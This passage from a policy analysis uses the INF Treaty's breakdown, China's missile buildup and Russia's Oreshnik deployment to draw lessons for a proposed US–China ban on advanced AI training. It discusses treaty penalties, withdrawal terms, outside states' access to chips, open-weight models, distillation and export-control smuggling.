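The annotated draft also has a rule for accidents. A country that discovers a training run above the limit on its territory must stop and report it, and the run can resume only with the agency's approval. Russia had no comparable procedure for admitting a mistake with the 9M729 missile and finding out the consequences.

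### Penalties agreed in advance

In *The death of the INF Treaty has lessons for arms control*, Nelson (2019) argues that countries will probably violate any long-lived treaty at some point, and that negotiators should plan for it. Nelson wants a standing body to manage disputes, agreed degrees of violation, and responses that begin almost automatically once the body finds a violation. Nelson's example is the "snapback" clause of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia or China could not protect Iran with a veto. For AI, Daley proposes graduated penalties, such as closer inspection or loss of access to the other side's market.

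The INF Treaty had a standing body, the Special Verification Commission, but it did not meet between 2003 and 2016. An AI commission would need regular meetings and a staff with its own data. The agency in the draft treaties would have both, although its conferences would review the whole treaty only every three years. Scher and colleagues say that interval may be too long.

Automatic penalties would have faced a more basic problem in the missile dispute, since the two governments never agreed that a violation had occurred. A penalty can't start automatically if the accused has to agree to the finding first. It would work better to penalize acts nobody could dispute, such as keeping inspectors out after the 24-hour deadline, disconnecting a monitoring device or refusing to explain a declared training run. If the INF Treaty had penalized refusals to answer questions, Russia would have faced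 a penalty for not answering those about its long-range flights, whatever the missile's true range. The penalties would have to be mild at first, because an innocent government might also refuse to cooperate in order to protect a secret.

The draft treaties go much further if there is credible evidence that a country is trying to build superintelligence. Any other member could then take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centers. These are meant as a last resort. The attacker would have to publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review each action afterwards.

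Scher and colleagues say that spelling out this threat makes it a better deterrent. They cite the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, and the American-led bombing of Iraq in 1998. None of the targets belonged to a country with nuclear weapons. The United States and China both have them, and neither could rely on a treaty to keep the other from retaliating for a strike on its data centers. The threat is most believable against weaker countries, so it would be least effective against the countries whose violations are most likely to matter.

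### Leaving the agreement

A country could leave the INF Treaty if "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its "supreme interests", and the draft AI treaties copy the clause. They lengthen the notice from six months to twelve and require the country, before leaving, to surrender or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues could not readily find such a condition in any earlier treaty. The country would still be subject to Protective Actions after leaving.

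If countries had to give up their AI when they withdrew, one that wanted to build banned AI would have no reason to comply. A country that left because it thought its rival was cheating would be disarming when it felt most threatened. Few governments would sign a treaty with this condition unless they shared the drafters' view of the danger. For those that do share it, an easy exit would defeat the treaty's purpose.

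Finke's shorter notice period is instead meant to let members stay ahead of a country outside the agreement. Finke imagines that such a country has just acquired enough chips to train a model at the limit and is starting to build a data center for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so members who gave four months' notice could stay ahead. About 28% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods. If no outside country had a realistic chance of building advanced AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

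The INF Treaty's record suggests that a notice period does little once the parties have lost trust in each other. The United States and Russia both suspended their obligations in February 2019, as soon as the six-month notice period began, and the United States tested a formerly banned missile sixteen days after it ended. North Korea's record is more mixed. It gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 and reversed the decision before the period ran out, but it left in 2003 and went on to build nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions.

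Finke would also end the agreement after five years, with a possible two-year extension, unless its members had agreed on conditions for relaxing the limits. A country that wanted to leave could then wait for the agreement to expire instead of accusing someone of violating it. But developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the last months preparing to race.

### Readiness to match a violator

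Finke assumes that material penalties would do little to constrain the great powers and that they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. They would have a stronger reason to comply if their rivals could match any violation. A country that knows its rival can quickly build the same thing can expect only a brief advantage from cheating. The rival also has less cause to panic over ambiguous evidence, since it can wait and still catch up. This reasoning partly motivated the American missile research of 2017, though the research did not bring Russia back into compliance.

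The case against readiness is that it requires the same working chips, practiced engineers and ready-to-use training methods that a violator needs. From outside, a country preparing to respond to a violation looks like one preparing to cheat. Baker notes that when verification is weak, countries are more tempted to break an agreement before the other side does. The temptation would be greatest if both could break out within weeks.

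Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a country takes three months to detect a violation and decide on a response. If the violator's breakout time, the time it needs to build a dangerous system, is two months with the chips it already has, it finishes before the other side begins to respond. If both sides had scrapped their chips and chip factories, and rebuilding took ten years, which Scher and colleagues think possible, the violator would have only a three-month head start on a ten-year project. The other side would have years to bargain, impose sanctions or start its own program. Greater readiness lets a country catch up sooner, but it also leaves less time for anyone to stop the violation.

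Matching also works best when the two sides are equally capable. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States broke the agreement, China could not match it quickly, so American readiness would alarm the Chinese even as it reassured Americans.

Being ready to build the same system as a violator helps a government that fears falling behind its rival, because it could then restore the balance. But if the government shares MIRI's fear of losing control of AI, building a second dangerous system would only add to the risk, so it needs a way to stop the violator.

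Scher and colleagues mention several ways to do that without airstrikes. The United States and China could fit their large chip clusters with switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's, or use chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep running. They could also put important data centers in third countries, whose governments could seize them if the owner left the agreement. But each government would be giving its rival the power to disable much of its AI during a crisis over something else. With a permanent switch, one false alarm would be enough to destroy those clusters.

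## China, the other states outside the ban, and the decision to leave

China was an outside state, meaning one that could build the banned missiles but had not joined the ban, so the INF Treaty's rules on inspection and compliance did not apply to it. As China's missile force grew, the United States and Russia gave up more by complying with the treaty.

### How an outside state changes a ban's value

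A country that leaves a two-country ban frees its rival to build the weapon too. Call the harm from the rival's new weapons H. In return, the country gains G from having the weapon against its rival and E from having it against outside states. It does better to stay as long as:

H > G + E

E counts only what the banned weapon adds to the permitted ones, so it may be small for a country whose ships and aircraft can already hit the same targets.

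With invented values of 10 for H, 4 for G and 1 for E, staying is better by 10 to 5. If an outside state builds a large force and E rises to 5, staying is still better, by 10 to 9. If the rival cheats instead, the country already suffers part of the harm whether it leaves or not, so the extra harm from leaving falls, say to 6. With E still at 1, staying is better by 6 to 5. But if the rival cheats and the outside state also arms, leaving is better by 9 to 6. Neither development alone would have made the country leave, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause.

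Governments also care about their reputations and their allies, and nobody can measure these quantities. Still, the comparison shows how a treaty could survive either a violation or a growing outside force, but not both.

China benefited from the ban without joining it. While the treaty held, the United States could not put missiles of this class on islands near China, and Russia could not put them along China's northern border.

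### The size of China's force

In April 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that 90% of China's missiles were in the banned class, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. When Senator Tom Cotton asked how many he had, Harris replied, "I have none, sir," as quoted in Fox News' *Adm. Harris*.

The most often repeated figures are slightly higher. The Washington Free Beacon's *China Opposes U.S. Withdrawal From Missile Treaty to Keep Advantage* takes them from an early 2019 report that put China's arsenal of ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles at more than 2,000. About 95% of these would have violated the treaty if China had been a party, including all of its medium-range and intermediate-range ballistic missiles and some of its short-range ones.

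The force has grown since. Army Recognition's *U.S. Intel* gives the Pentagon's count from December 2024, and *New Pentagon maps show the reach of China's expanding missile force* gives figures from the report that followed a year later:

| Date | Chinese ground-launched missiles | Share or number in the banned class |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | No total given | 90% |
| Early 2019 | More than 2,000, ballistic and cruise | About 95% |
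| December 2024 | 3,100, ballistic only | At most 2,700, since 400 were intercontinental |
| December 2025 | No total given | At least 1,850: 1,300 medium-range and 550 intermediate-range |

The 2,700 missiles in the third row are 87% of that year's total, but some of them have ranges under 500 kilometers, so the banned class has probably become a smaller share of a larger arsenal. The 1,850 missiles in the last row nearly equal the 1,846 that the Soviet Union destroyed under the treaty. From the Chinese mainland, missiles of these ranges can reach Taiwan, the American bases in Japan and, at the upper end, Guam.

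### Russia complained first

Russia was unhappy with the imbalance well before the United States was. In 2005 its defense minister, Sergei Ivanov, asked his American counterpart, Donald Rumsfeld, how the United States would react if Russia left the treaty. In February 2007 Ivanov and the chief of the general staff, Yury Baluyevsky, publicly called for Russia to leave.

Gottemoeller (2007) reports their reasons in *The INF Conundrum*. Ivanov said that North Korea, China, India, Pakistan, Iran and Israel were acquiring such missiles while Russia could not. An INF-range missile fired from any of the six could reach Russian territory but not the continental United States. Baluyevsky also objected to American plans for missile defenses in Poland and the Czech Republic.

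Rose Gottemoeller, who then ran a research center in Moscow and would later handle the American charge against Russia, answered that withdrawal should be a last resort and that Russia had hardly tried anything else. Russia could ask for an exception to extend the range of one existing missile, though Washington would probably want one too. Or it could propose bringing more countries into the ban, and it had a good reason to do so because North Korean test missiles had recently come down close to Russia.

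These complaints may help explain the 9M729. Vaddi (2019), in *An Emerging China-Russia Axis?*, told a congressional commission that Russia may have begun developing the missile in the same years, and that it did so to address concerns raised by Ivanov and President Vladimir Putin. Ivanov had called Russia's adherence to the treaty a "mistake". If Vaddi is right, the states outside the treaty gave Russia a motive to cheat as well as giving the United States a motive to leave.

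Russia's deployments of the missile fit this account only loosely. One of the first known units was at Kapustin Yar, which is much closer to NATO territory than to China. Russia could have wanted the missile to counter its eastern neighbors and then found it useful in Europe, or it could have been using those neighbors as an excuse from the start.

### The attempt to widen the treaty

In Moscow on 12 October 2007, Putin told the visiting American secretaries of state and defense that Russia would find it hard to stay in the treaty unless other countries accepted the same limits. Thirteen days later, Russia and the United States presented a joint proposal at the United Nations.

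In the *Joint U.S.-Russian Statement on the Treaty* (U.S. Department of State, 2007), the United States and Russia reaffirmed their support for the INF Treaty but pointed out that it restricted only a few countries, chiefly themselves. They invited other governments to consider making the ban worldwide. Countries that joined would renounce INF-range missiles, destroy any they had and end the programs that produced them.

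The only benefit the two governments offered in return was a safer world. They proposed no cuts to their own remaining weapons, no security guarantees for countries that disarmed, and no date or place for negotiations. Their speakers also differed in emphasis. According to the United Nations' *Number of Missiles Relevant to Treaty Grows ‘Quantitatively and Qualitatively’ Each Day* (2007), Vitaly Churkin, for Russia, repeated the call to widen the treaty, while Christina Rocca, for the United States, described the purpose as drawing attention to the spread of these missiles.

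In February 2008 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, presented an outline of a wider agreement to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, but no negotiations followed.

China did not respond, for understandable reasons. The United States and Russia had already destroyed their missiles of this class, so a wider ban would have required no further cuts from them, but China would have lost most of its missile force. The United States would still have had its bombers and the Tomahawks on its ships and submarines off the Chinese coast, while China had no comparable navy or air force. China would also have remained far behind in nuclear weapons. Even in 2019, by Vaddi's figures, it had fewer than 300 warheads and between 75 and 100 intercontinental missiles.

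The 1987 bargain was also uneven because the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. As Gottemoeller (2007) wrote in *LOOKING BACK*, an outcome need not be symmetrical, but each side must see it as right for its own security. In return for its cuts, the Soviet Union secured the removal of American missiles that could strike its territory from Western Europe. China would not have secured the removal of any American missiles by joining, because the treaty had already eliminated them.

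A serious offer would therefore have had to include something China wanted, such as limits on American sea-launched missiles in the western Pacific or on missile defenses. Vaddi notes that Chinese officials resented Washington's refusal to discuss their own arms control proposals. The United States had kept its sea-launched missiles out of the treaty in 1987 and showed no wish to bargain them away twenty years later.

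To the end, Chinese officials kept urging Washington and Moscow to settle their differences and save the treaty, and kept saying that China would not join a wider one. This position was consistent with China's interests, though critics called it hypocritical. China could also argue that the countries with by far the largest nuclear arsenals should reduce them first. That argument has weakened somewhat, since by the Pentagon's count China had 400 intercontinental missiles in 2024, at least four times Vaddi's figure.

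### Whether the United States needed ground-launched missiles

Harris complained in 2017 that the United States was "being taken to the cleaners by countries that are not signatories", but wanted to renegotiate the treaty and said the United States was right to observe it in the meantime. The next year, in testimony reported in the Washington Free Beacon's *PACOM Chief*, Harris blamed the treaty, "among other things", for the lack of any American ground-based missile that could threaten China.

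Other officers were less concerned. General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate in 2017 that the treaty did not prevent the armed forces from meeting any current requirement. The forces needed to hit targets at these ranges, but the missiles did not have to be launched from the ground. In the comparison above, Selva thought E was close to zero.

Supporters of ground-launched missiles replied that a truck on an island costs much less than a destroyer and is harder to find. A ship has to share its launch tubes between attack and defense, and it usually returns to port to reload. China also built its missiles to hit targets such as ships and air bases. But the trucks would have to be based on islands, and most of the suitable ones in the western Pacific belong to allies. When the treaty ended, Australia and South Korea said they had no plans to host such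 missiles.

On this evidence, the treaty put the United States at some disadvantage in Asia, but not one that forced it to withdraw from the treaty. Its commanders could do the same job in more expensive ways, and they had no agreed place to put the cheaper weapon.

### The reasons given for leaving

When President Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw from the treaty, he said that Russia had violated it and that China was building the missiles freely. He said the United States would have to develop them too unless Russia and China both agreed to stop. In Moscow days later, John Bolton, the national security adviser, said the treaty covered only two countries while many had such missiles. Bolton had argued in 2011, three years before the United States publicly accused Russia of a violation, that the United States should either widen the treaty or leave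 it.

When the treaty ended, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that Russia alone was responsible because it had violated the treaty. The next day the new defense secretary, Mark Esper, told reporters that he wanted to put ground-launched missiles in Asia, preferably within months.

The withdrawal clause gave the United States a reason to stress Russia's conduct in its official statements. A party that left had to describe the "extraordinary events" behind its decision, and Article XV required these to be "related to the subject matter of this Treaty". A breach by the other side fits that wording better than the gradual growth of a third country's arsenal over decades. The violation also let the United States suspend its obligations at once instead of waiting out the six months' notice, and made it easier for the NATO allies to support the decision to leave.

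The United States gave notice on 2 February 2019 and cited Russia's noncompliance as the extraordinary event. The withdrawal took effect on 2 August.

Russian officials said that Washington had wanted to leave anyway and used the 9M729 as a pretext. Bolton's record supports that view in his own case. But the United States could have given notice of withdrawal over China at any time, and two earlier administrations did not. The Obama administration stayed in even though it knew about both the Russian violation and the Chinese missiles. Trump's advisers were the first to face both problems with little attachment to arms control.

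The United States probably would not have withdrawn without Russia's violation, because it would have had to abandon a working treaty against its allies' wishes. China made the administration more willing to leave and less interested in repairing the treaty. If Russia had destroyed every 9M729 in early 2019, that would have resolved Pompeo's stated complaint but not Trump's complaint about China.

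### Where the American missiles went

Governments reveal something about their motives by where they send new weapons. The US Army's main new system is the Typhon, a truck-drawn launcher for missiles that include the Tomahawk. It uses a version of the Mk 41, the naval launcher that Russia had complained about in Romania. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) reports that the Typhon went first to the Philippines for exercises in April 2024, then to Australia in July 2025. The Army's new hypersonic missile also went to Australia on its first trip abroad.

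The choice of the Philippines for the first Typhon fits the view that the United States wanted the missiles mainly for China. But the Typhon arrived more than four and a half years after the treaty ended, so either the gap that Harris described wasn't very urgent or the Army couldn't fill it quickly. The choice is also weak evidence of what Trump's advisers were thinking in 2018, because President Joe Biden's administration made it.

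In September 2023 the US Navy also took a launcher to Europe, for an exercise on the Danish island of Bornholm. It was another version of the Mk 41, packed in a shipping container. The launcher is designed to fire Tomahawks, although Liang notes that the US military had not yet test-fired one from it.

The larger European plan, announced by the American and German governments in July 2024, was for an American unit with Typhons and hypersonic missiles to begin visiting Germany in 2026. In May 2026 Trump announced that he would cut American forces in Germany, and German officials took this to mean that the plan would not go ahead, according to Defense News' *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (2026).

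People have given different reasons for the cancellation. Chancellor Friedrich Merz pointed to American stocks depleted by the wars in Iran and Ukraine, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US approves sale of Tomahawk missiles to Germany*. ntv's *Streichen USA "Tomahawks" für Deutschland aus Rücksicht auf Moskau?* (2026) describes a German media report that Pentagon officials feared provoking Russia. Merz had also quarreled with Trump. Whatever the reason, the administration was willing to give up its missile deployment in Europe, where the problem that led to the treaty had arisen.

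Germany now intends to buy the weapons itself. At a NATO summit in Ankara in July 2026, the German and US governments signed a letter of intent for Tomahawks and Typhon launchers, and Washington promised to approve the sale in August. Hoffmann (2026) wrote in *Germany's Tomahawk Procurement* on 4 October that the governments had still not formalized the sale, though it would probably go ahead. Germany has set aside almost €3.4 billion. Hoffmann subtracts about €440 million for launchers and €1.2 billion for support, which leaves enough for some 440 missiles at €4 million each.

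Deliveries will be slow, because the US Navy is replacing the missiles it fired at Iran, and Japan, Australia and the Netherlands are ahead in the queue. Hoffmann's optimistic estimate is that the first missiles will arrive by 2030. Internal German documents give 2031, according to Großwald's *Pistorius and Hegseth Sign a Statement of Intent on US Arms Production* (2026).

Germany, like China, was never a party to the INF Treaty, but West Germany promised to scrap its Pershing IA missiles so that the treaty could go ahead. Almost forty years later, Germany is paying for missiles with several times the range of the Pershing IA.

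### Russia's moratorium

In 2019 Putin promised that Russia would not deploy INF-range missiles in any region until American ones arrived there. The United States and its allies rejected the offer because they believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In October 2020 Putin also proposed mutual inspections. NATO would be allowed to inspect Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, to confirm it had no 9M729s, and Russia could inspect the missile-defense launchers in Romania and Poland.

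A new Russian version in December 2021 would have barred both countries from placing such missiles abroad, or at home within range of the other. The United States was willing to discuss limits, but it left the talks when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The Russian text also had the old treaty's weakness of restricting American missiles while putting no limit on China. It would have kept American missiles out of the Philippines, even though a Tomahawk can't reach Russia from there.

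Russia ended the moratorium on 4 August 2025. Its foreign ministry cited the Typhons in the Philippines and Australia, the containerized launcher, and a new American missile called PrSM, which had flown farther than 499 kilometers in 2021. The ministry pointed out that under the old treaty this test would have made every HIMARS, the rocket launcher that fired the missile, illegal. Many armies use HIMARS. A revived ban with the same rule would therefore require the United States to give up far more than the old one did.

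### The Oreshnik

The timing suggests that Russia had another reason to drop the moratorium, which was that it had a new missile, the Oreshnik, ready to deploy. The Oreshnik is a ballistic missile built from two stages of a Russian intercontinental missile. Lewis (2025), in *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, puts its probable range at around 3,500 kilometers with several warheads, and compares it in size and function to the SS-20.

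Russia first used the missile on 21 November 2024, firing it from Kapustin Yar at a factory in Dnipro, Ukraine, about 800 kilometers away. It carried inert projectiles. Starchak (2024), in *Russia’s Hypersonic Missile Attack on Ukraine Was an Attempt at Blackmail*, judged that the strike had little military value and that its real purpose was to intimidate Europeans. Putin called the strike a test, so Russia could argue that it had not deployed anything and that the moratorium still held.

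According to the commander of Russia's missile forces, Putin ordered the Oreshnik in July 2023. That was nine months before the first Typhon reached the Philippines and a year before the announcement about Germany, so the Oreshnik can't have begun as a response to either. But the US Army was already developing the Typhon by then, and Russian planners could have expected it to appear in Europe.

On 1 August 2025, Putin said that serial production had begun. Russia ended the moratorium three days later. Satellite images studied by Lewis and two colleagues show that construction crews started clearing a disused airfield at Krichev, in eastern Belarus, between 4 and 14 August. They rebuilt its railhead in a style that Russia's strategic missile forces use. Russia had threatened to end the moratorium when the Typhon went to the Philippines, but waited sixteen months to do it.

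Belarusian President Lukashenko had expected the Oreshnik missiles in 2026, but he announced that they had entered combat duty on 17 December 2025. *Belarus Liable for Oreshnik but Lacks Control* (Taranov, 2026) describes a battalion with three launchers that could grow to about ten. A colonel at the Belarusian military academy described the planned expansion as a response to American Typhons in Germany. Russia fired a second Oreshnik at Ukraine on 8 January 2026, again from Kapustin Yar.

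It is uncertain how much Oreshnik equipment is in Belarus. Belarus Partisan's *Oreshnik Missile in Belarus* (2026) collects the conflicting reports. One describes Russian footage of mobile launchers on forest roads, while Taranov says the official video of the ceremony showed no launchers. *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence chief said units of Russia's 101st Missile Brigade, which has the Oreshnik, were in Belarus. Belarus Partisan found no separate confirmation.

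The move adds little military power. The airfield is about five kilometers from the Russian border, and Lithuania's intelligence service, the VSD, notes that the missile could already reach the region from Russian territory. The VSD also expects Russia to keep full control of the missiles and to gain influence over Belarus. The move therefore seems to have a political purpose, aimed at European governments and at Minsk.

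The stated reason for the deployment is now much weaker. The American unit that was supposed to bring Typhons to Germany is apparently not coming, and Germany's own launchers are years away. There is no sign that Russia has withdrawn the Oreshnik. According to Lenta.ru's *Размещение «Орешника» в Белоруссии* (2026), the Belarusian foreign minister, Maxim Ryzhenkov, still called the deployment a forced measure in November 2026, but attributed it to the militarization of EU countries.

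## States and companies outside an AI ban

If the United States and China banned advanced AI between themselves, every other country would remain free to build it, just as China was free to build the missiles that the INF Treaty banned for the United States and the Soviet Union. No other country has resources close to those of the United States and China, but some could quickly build what the ban forbids. Which countries could do so, and how soon, depends mostly on where the ban sets its limit.

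### Who has the chips

Two countries hold most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models.

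In an earlier count that covered only large clusters of chips, Epoch AI found that Germany, Japan and France, long among the leaders in supercomputing, now play marginal roles. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have about 5% of the world's AI compute in 2031, and that other countries outside the United States and China will have about 11%.

| Estimate | United States | China | Everyone else |
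|---|---|---|---|
| Large chip clusters, May 2025 (Epoch AI) | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| Compute added since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Projection for 2031 (Europe 2031) | just under 70% | about 15% | about 16% |

Outsiders with a small share of the world's AI chips could still carry out training runs that the ban prohibits. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the outsiders' 18% would be about 3 million. At half their peak speed, about 780 H100s can reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 30 days. On these rough figures, outsiders already have enough chips for nearly 4,000 prohibited training runs a month.

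A run a thousand times larger would need about 780,000 H100s for the same month, or a quarter of the outsiders' total. No single outside country could easily gather that many.

Under a limit as low as the draft's, almost any country with an AI company could build a banned model within weeks. France has Mistral, which trains its own large models and publishes the weights of many of them. Under a limit near today's largest training runs, countries outside the ban are much further from building one. The writer Dror Poleg, using Epoch AI's database of notable models, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute. This shows that outsiders have not trained at that scale, but it doesn't rule out that they could.

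Some of the chips outside the two countries belong to American companies. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. An American law could forbid them to train a banned model in Malaysia as easily as in Texas. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes what a country's companies do from what happens on its territory. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one is in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one, while four are in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov caution that neither link gives a government control.

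Hosting data centers may matter more in future. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 gigawatts of very large data center projects planned in the rest of the world, more than the 21 gigawatts it forecasts for all of Europe by 2031. Australia, Malaysia and Japan also have plans for sites of several hundred megawatts. A host government that rejected the ban could seize such a site and have a working data center, but it would probably struggle to get replacement chips.

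### How AI abilities spread

A state or company outside the ban could start from a downloaded open-weight model. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so the gap between Chinese and American models is a rough guide to the gap between open and closed ones. Finke estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind. At the pace METR measured, the length of tasks that models can complete doubles nearly twice in that time, so the trailing models would manage tasks about a quarter as long as the leading models could.

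The American lead over China appears smaller on Arena, a popular leaderboard that ranks models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. Stanford found that the lead shrank from at least 17.5 percentage points in early 2023 to 2.7 by early 2026, according to *US vs China*, a website that compares the two countries. Because Arena relies on these preferences, it may miss differences on long or difficult work.

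The founders could stop publishing new weights, but they could not recall those already released. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) argues that open models and the chips that run them are already so widespread that even the major powers together could probably never control them fully. The paper is mainly about weapons such as AI-guided drones, which can run on cheap chips. Its argument is weaker for a system that takes thousands of chips to train.

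An outsider could also get the best closed models by stealing them. A trillion-parameter model of two terabytes would take about four and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A ban could reduce this danger by preventing stronger models from being built, but the founders' existing models would still be worth stealing.

More efficient training is the only one of these routes that could take an outsider past the founders. Epoch AI's best guess is that compute needs fall tenfold a year. At that rate, the result that now takes 780,000 H100s for a month would take 7,800 H100s for a month two years from now, which many countries could afford. But companies in the founders' countries do much of the research that makes training more efficient, so a ban that restricted this research would slow the outsiders too.

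### The distillation dispute

In distillation, developers train a weaker "student" model on a strong "teacher" model's answers to their questions. They only need a way to send the teacher questions, not access to its parameters. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents to see how developers use distillation (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip*, AsiaOne, 2026).

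In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to developers who are short of chips, because they can pay for a difficult answer once and use it many times.

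American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026 and warned that some of it could be theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended it as a standard technique. According to an American official, the regulators were open to acting against theft but made no firm commitments. A few weeks later, Reuters reported, based on more than 80 papers and patents, that Chinese military researchers had also trained systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, AsiaOne, 2026).

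On 8 September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of breaking American companies' terms of use by extracting billions of tokens from their models since at least late 2024. The three American security agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. They also said the companies got around regional restrictions through a gray market of resellers called "transfer stations", and that software switched to another route when one was blocked.

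The agencies accepted that distillation itself is legitimate, but claimed that it formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. They also called DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it left out the cost of the distilled data. Stan (2026) noted in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that this figure had persuaded markets that a leading model could be built cheaply. If the agencies are right, an outsider with no model to distill could not repeat DeepSeek's result for close to that price.

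The advisory describes methods in detail but gives little information about how much they achieved, and no estimate of how much worse any Chinese model would have been without American data. Some of its dates are also inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3.

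A few billion tokens are a small share of the trillions on which developers pre-train large models, but the Shanghai project shows that developers think a few thousand well-chosen examples are worth collecting.

By November the two sides were arguing mainly about how much distillation had helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In documents Reuters reviewed, the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but does not tell companies to distill American models.

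Both explanations are compatible with the evidence so far. For a ban, which one is right matters less than the fact that distillation depends on someone else's progress. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much would leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs, and Reuters notes that it can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. If the founders stopped building stronger models, outsiders could use distillation to approach the founders' level but would need other methods to go beyond it.

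### Chips as leverage

The United States and the Soviet Union could not have stopped China from building missiles by refusing to sell it parts, because China made its own. Advanced AI chips, by contrast, depend on a few suppliers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading ones, according to Stanford HAI. TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and much of the memory comes from South Korea. If Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea cooperated with the two countries that founded the ban, an outsider would have almost nowhere to buy advanced chips. But the ban would then involve at least five governments, and each of the three suppliers' governments could ask for something in return.

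The United States already uses chip supply to influence other countries. Its newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Data centers abroad need an American license to receive advanced chips if they will rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) explains that officials feared Chinese companies could get around the export controls by renting chips in Southeast Asia.

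The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the US are exempt if the seller reports the sale, so the government cares more about who owns the chips than where they are. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose access to chips.

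An outsider might instead design its own chips and pay a foreign factory to make them. The rule also makes this harder because it leaves factories fewer ways to show that a design is exempt from the controls, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

China also has leverage. It has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors, and supplies more than 5% of American chipmakers' equipment and materials, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*. Epoch AI estimates that China is still 2.7 times as exposed to a chip supply shock as the United States. The two countries now use their positions against each other, but under a shared ban they could use them against outsiders, who would need chips from the United States and raw materials from China.

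### Whether the leverage would last

American export controls have failed to keep large numbers of AI chips out of China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all China's AI compute. Part of the evidence comes from the market inside China, where journalists have interviewed sellers, seen contracts and photographed chips. Epoch AI cautions that some of these chips probably also appear in the evidence from smuggling routes, so the two can't simply be added.

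Trade records also suggest that restricted chips are reaching China. According to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China. Two countries' trade figures can differ for innocent reasons, but a gap this large is suspicious. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that Nvidia is also under scrutiny over $12 billion in reported deals with Megaspeed, a company some of whose chips may have gone to China. The analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China.

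Such smuggling should be harder under a joint ban, because China would be enforcing the controls and inspectors would be tracking new chips. The smugglers in these cases were supplying the world's second-largest economy, and its government was not helping to stop them. But an outsider would need far fewer chips than have been smuggled into China. Even by Epoch AI's lowest estimate, those chips would be enough for about 370 simultaneous training runs at the draft's limit.

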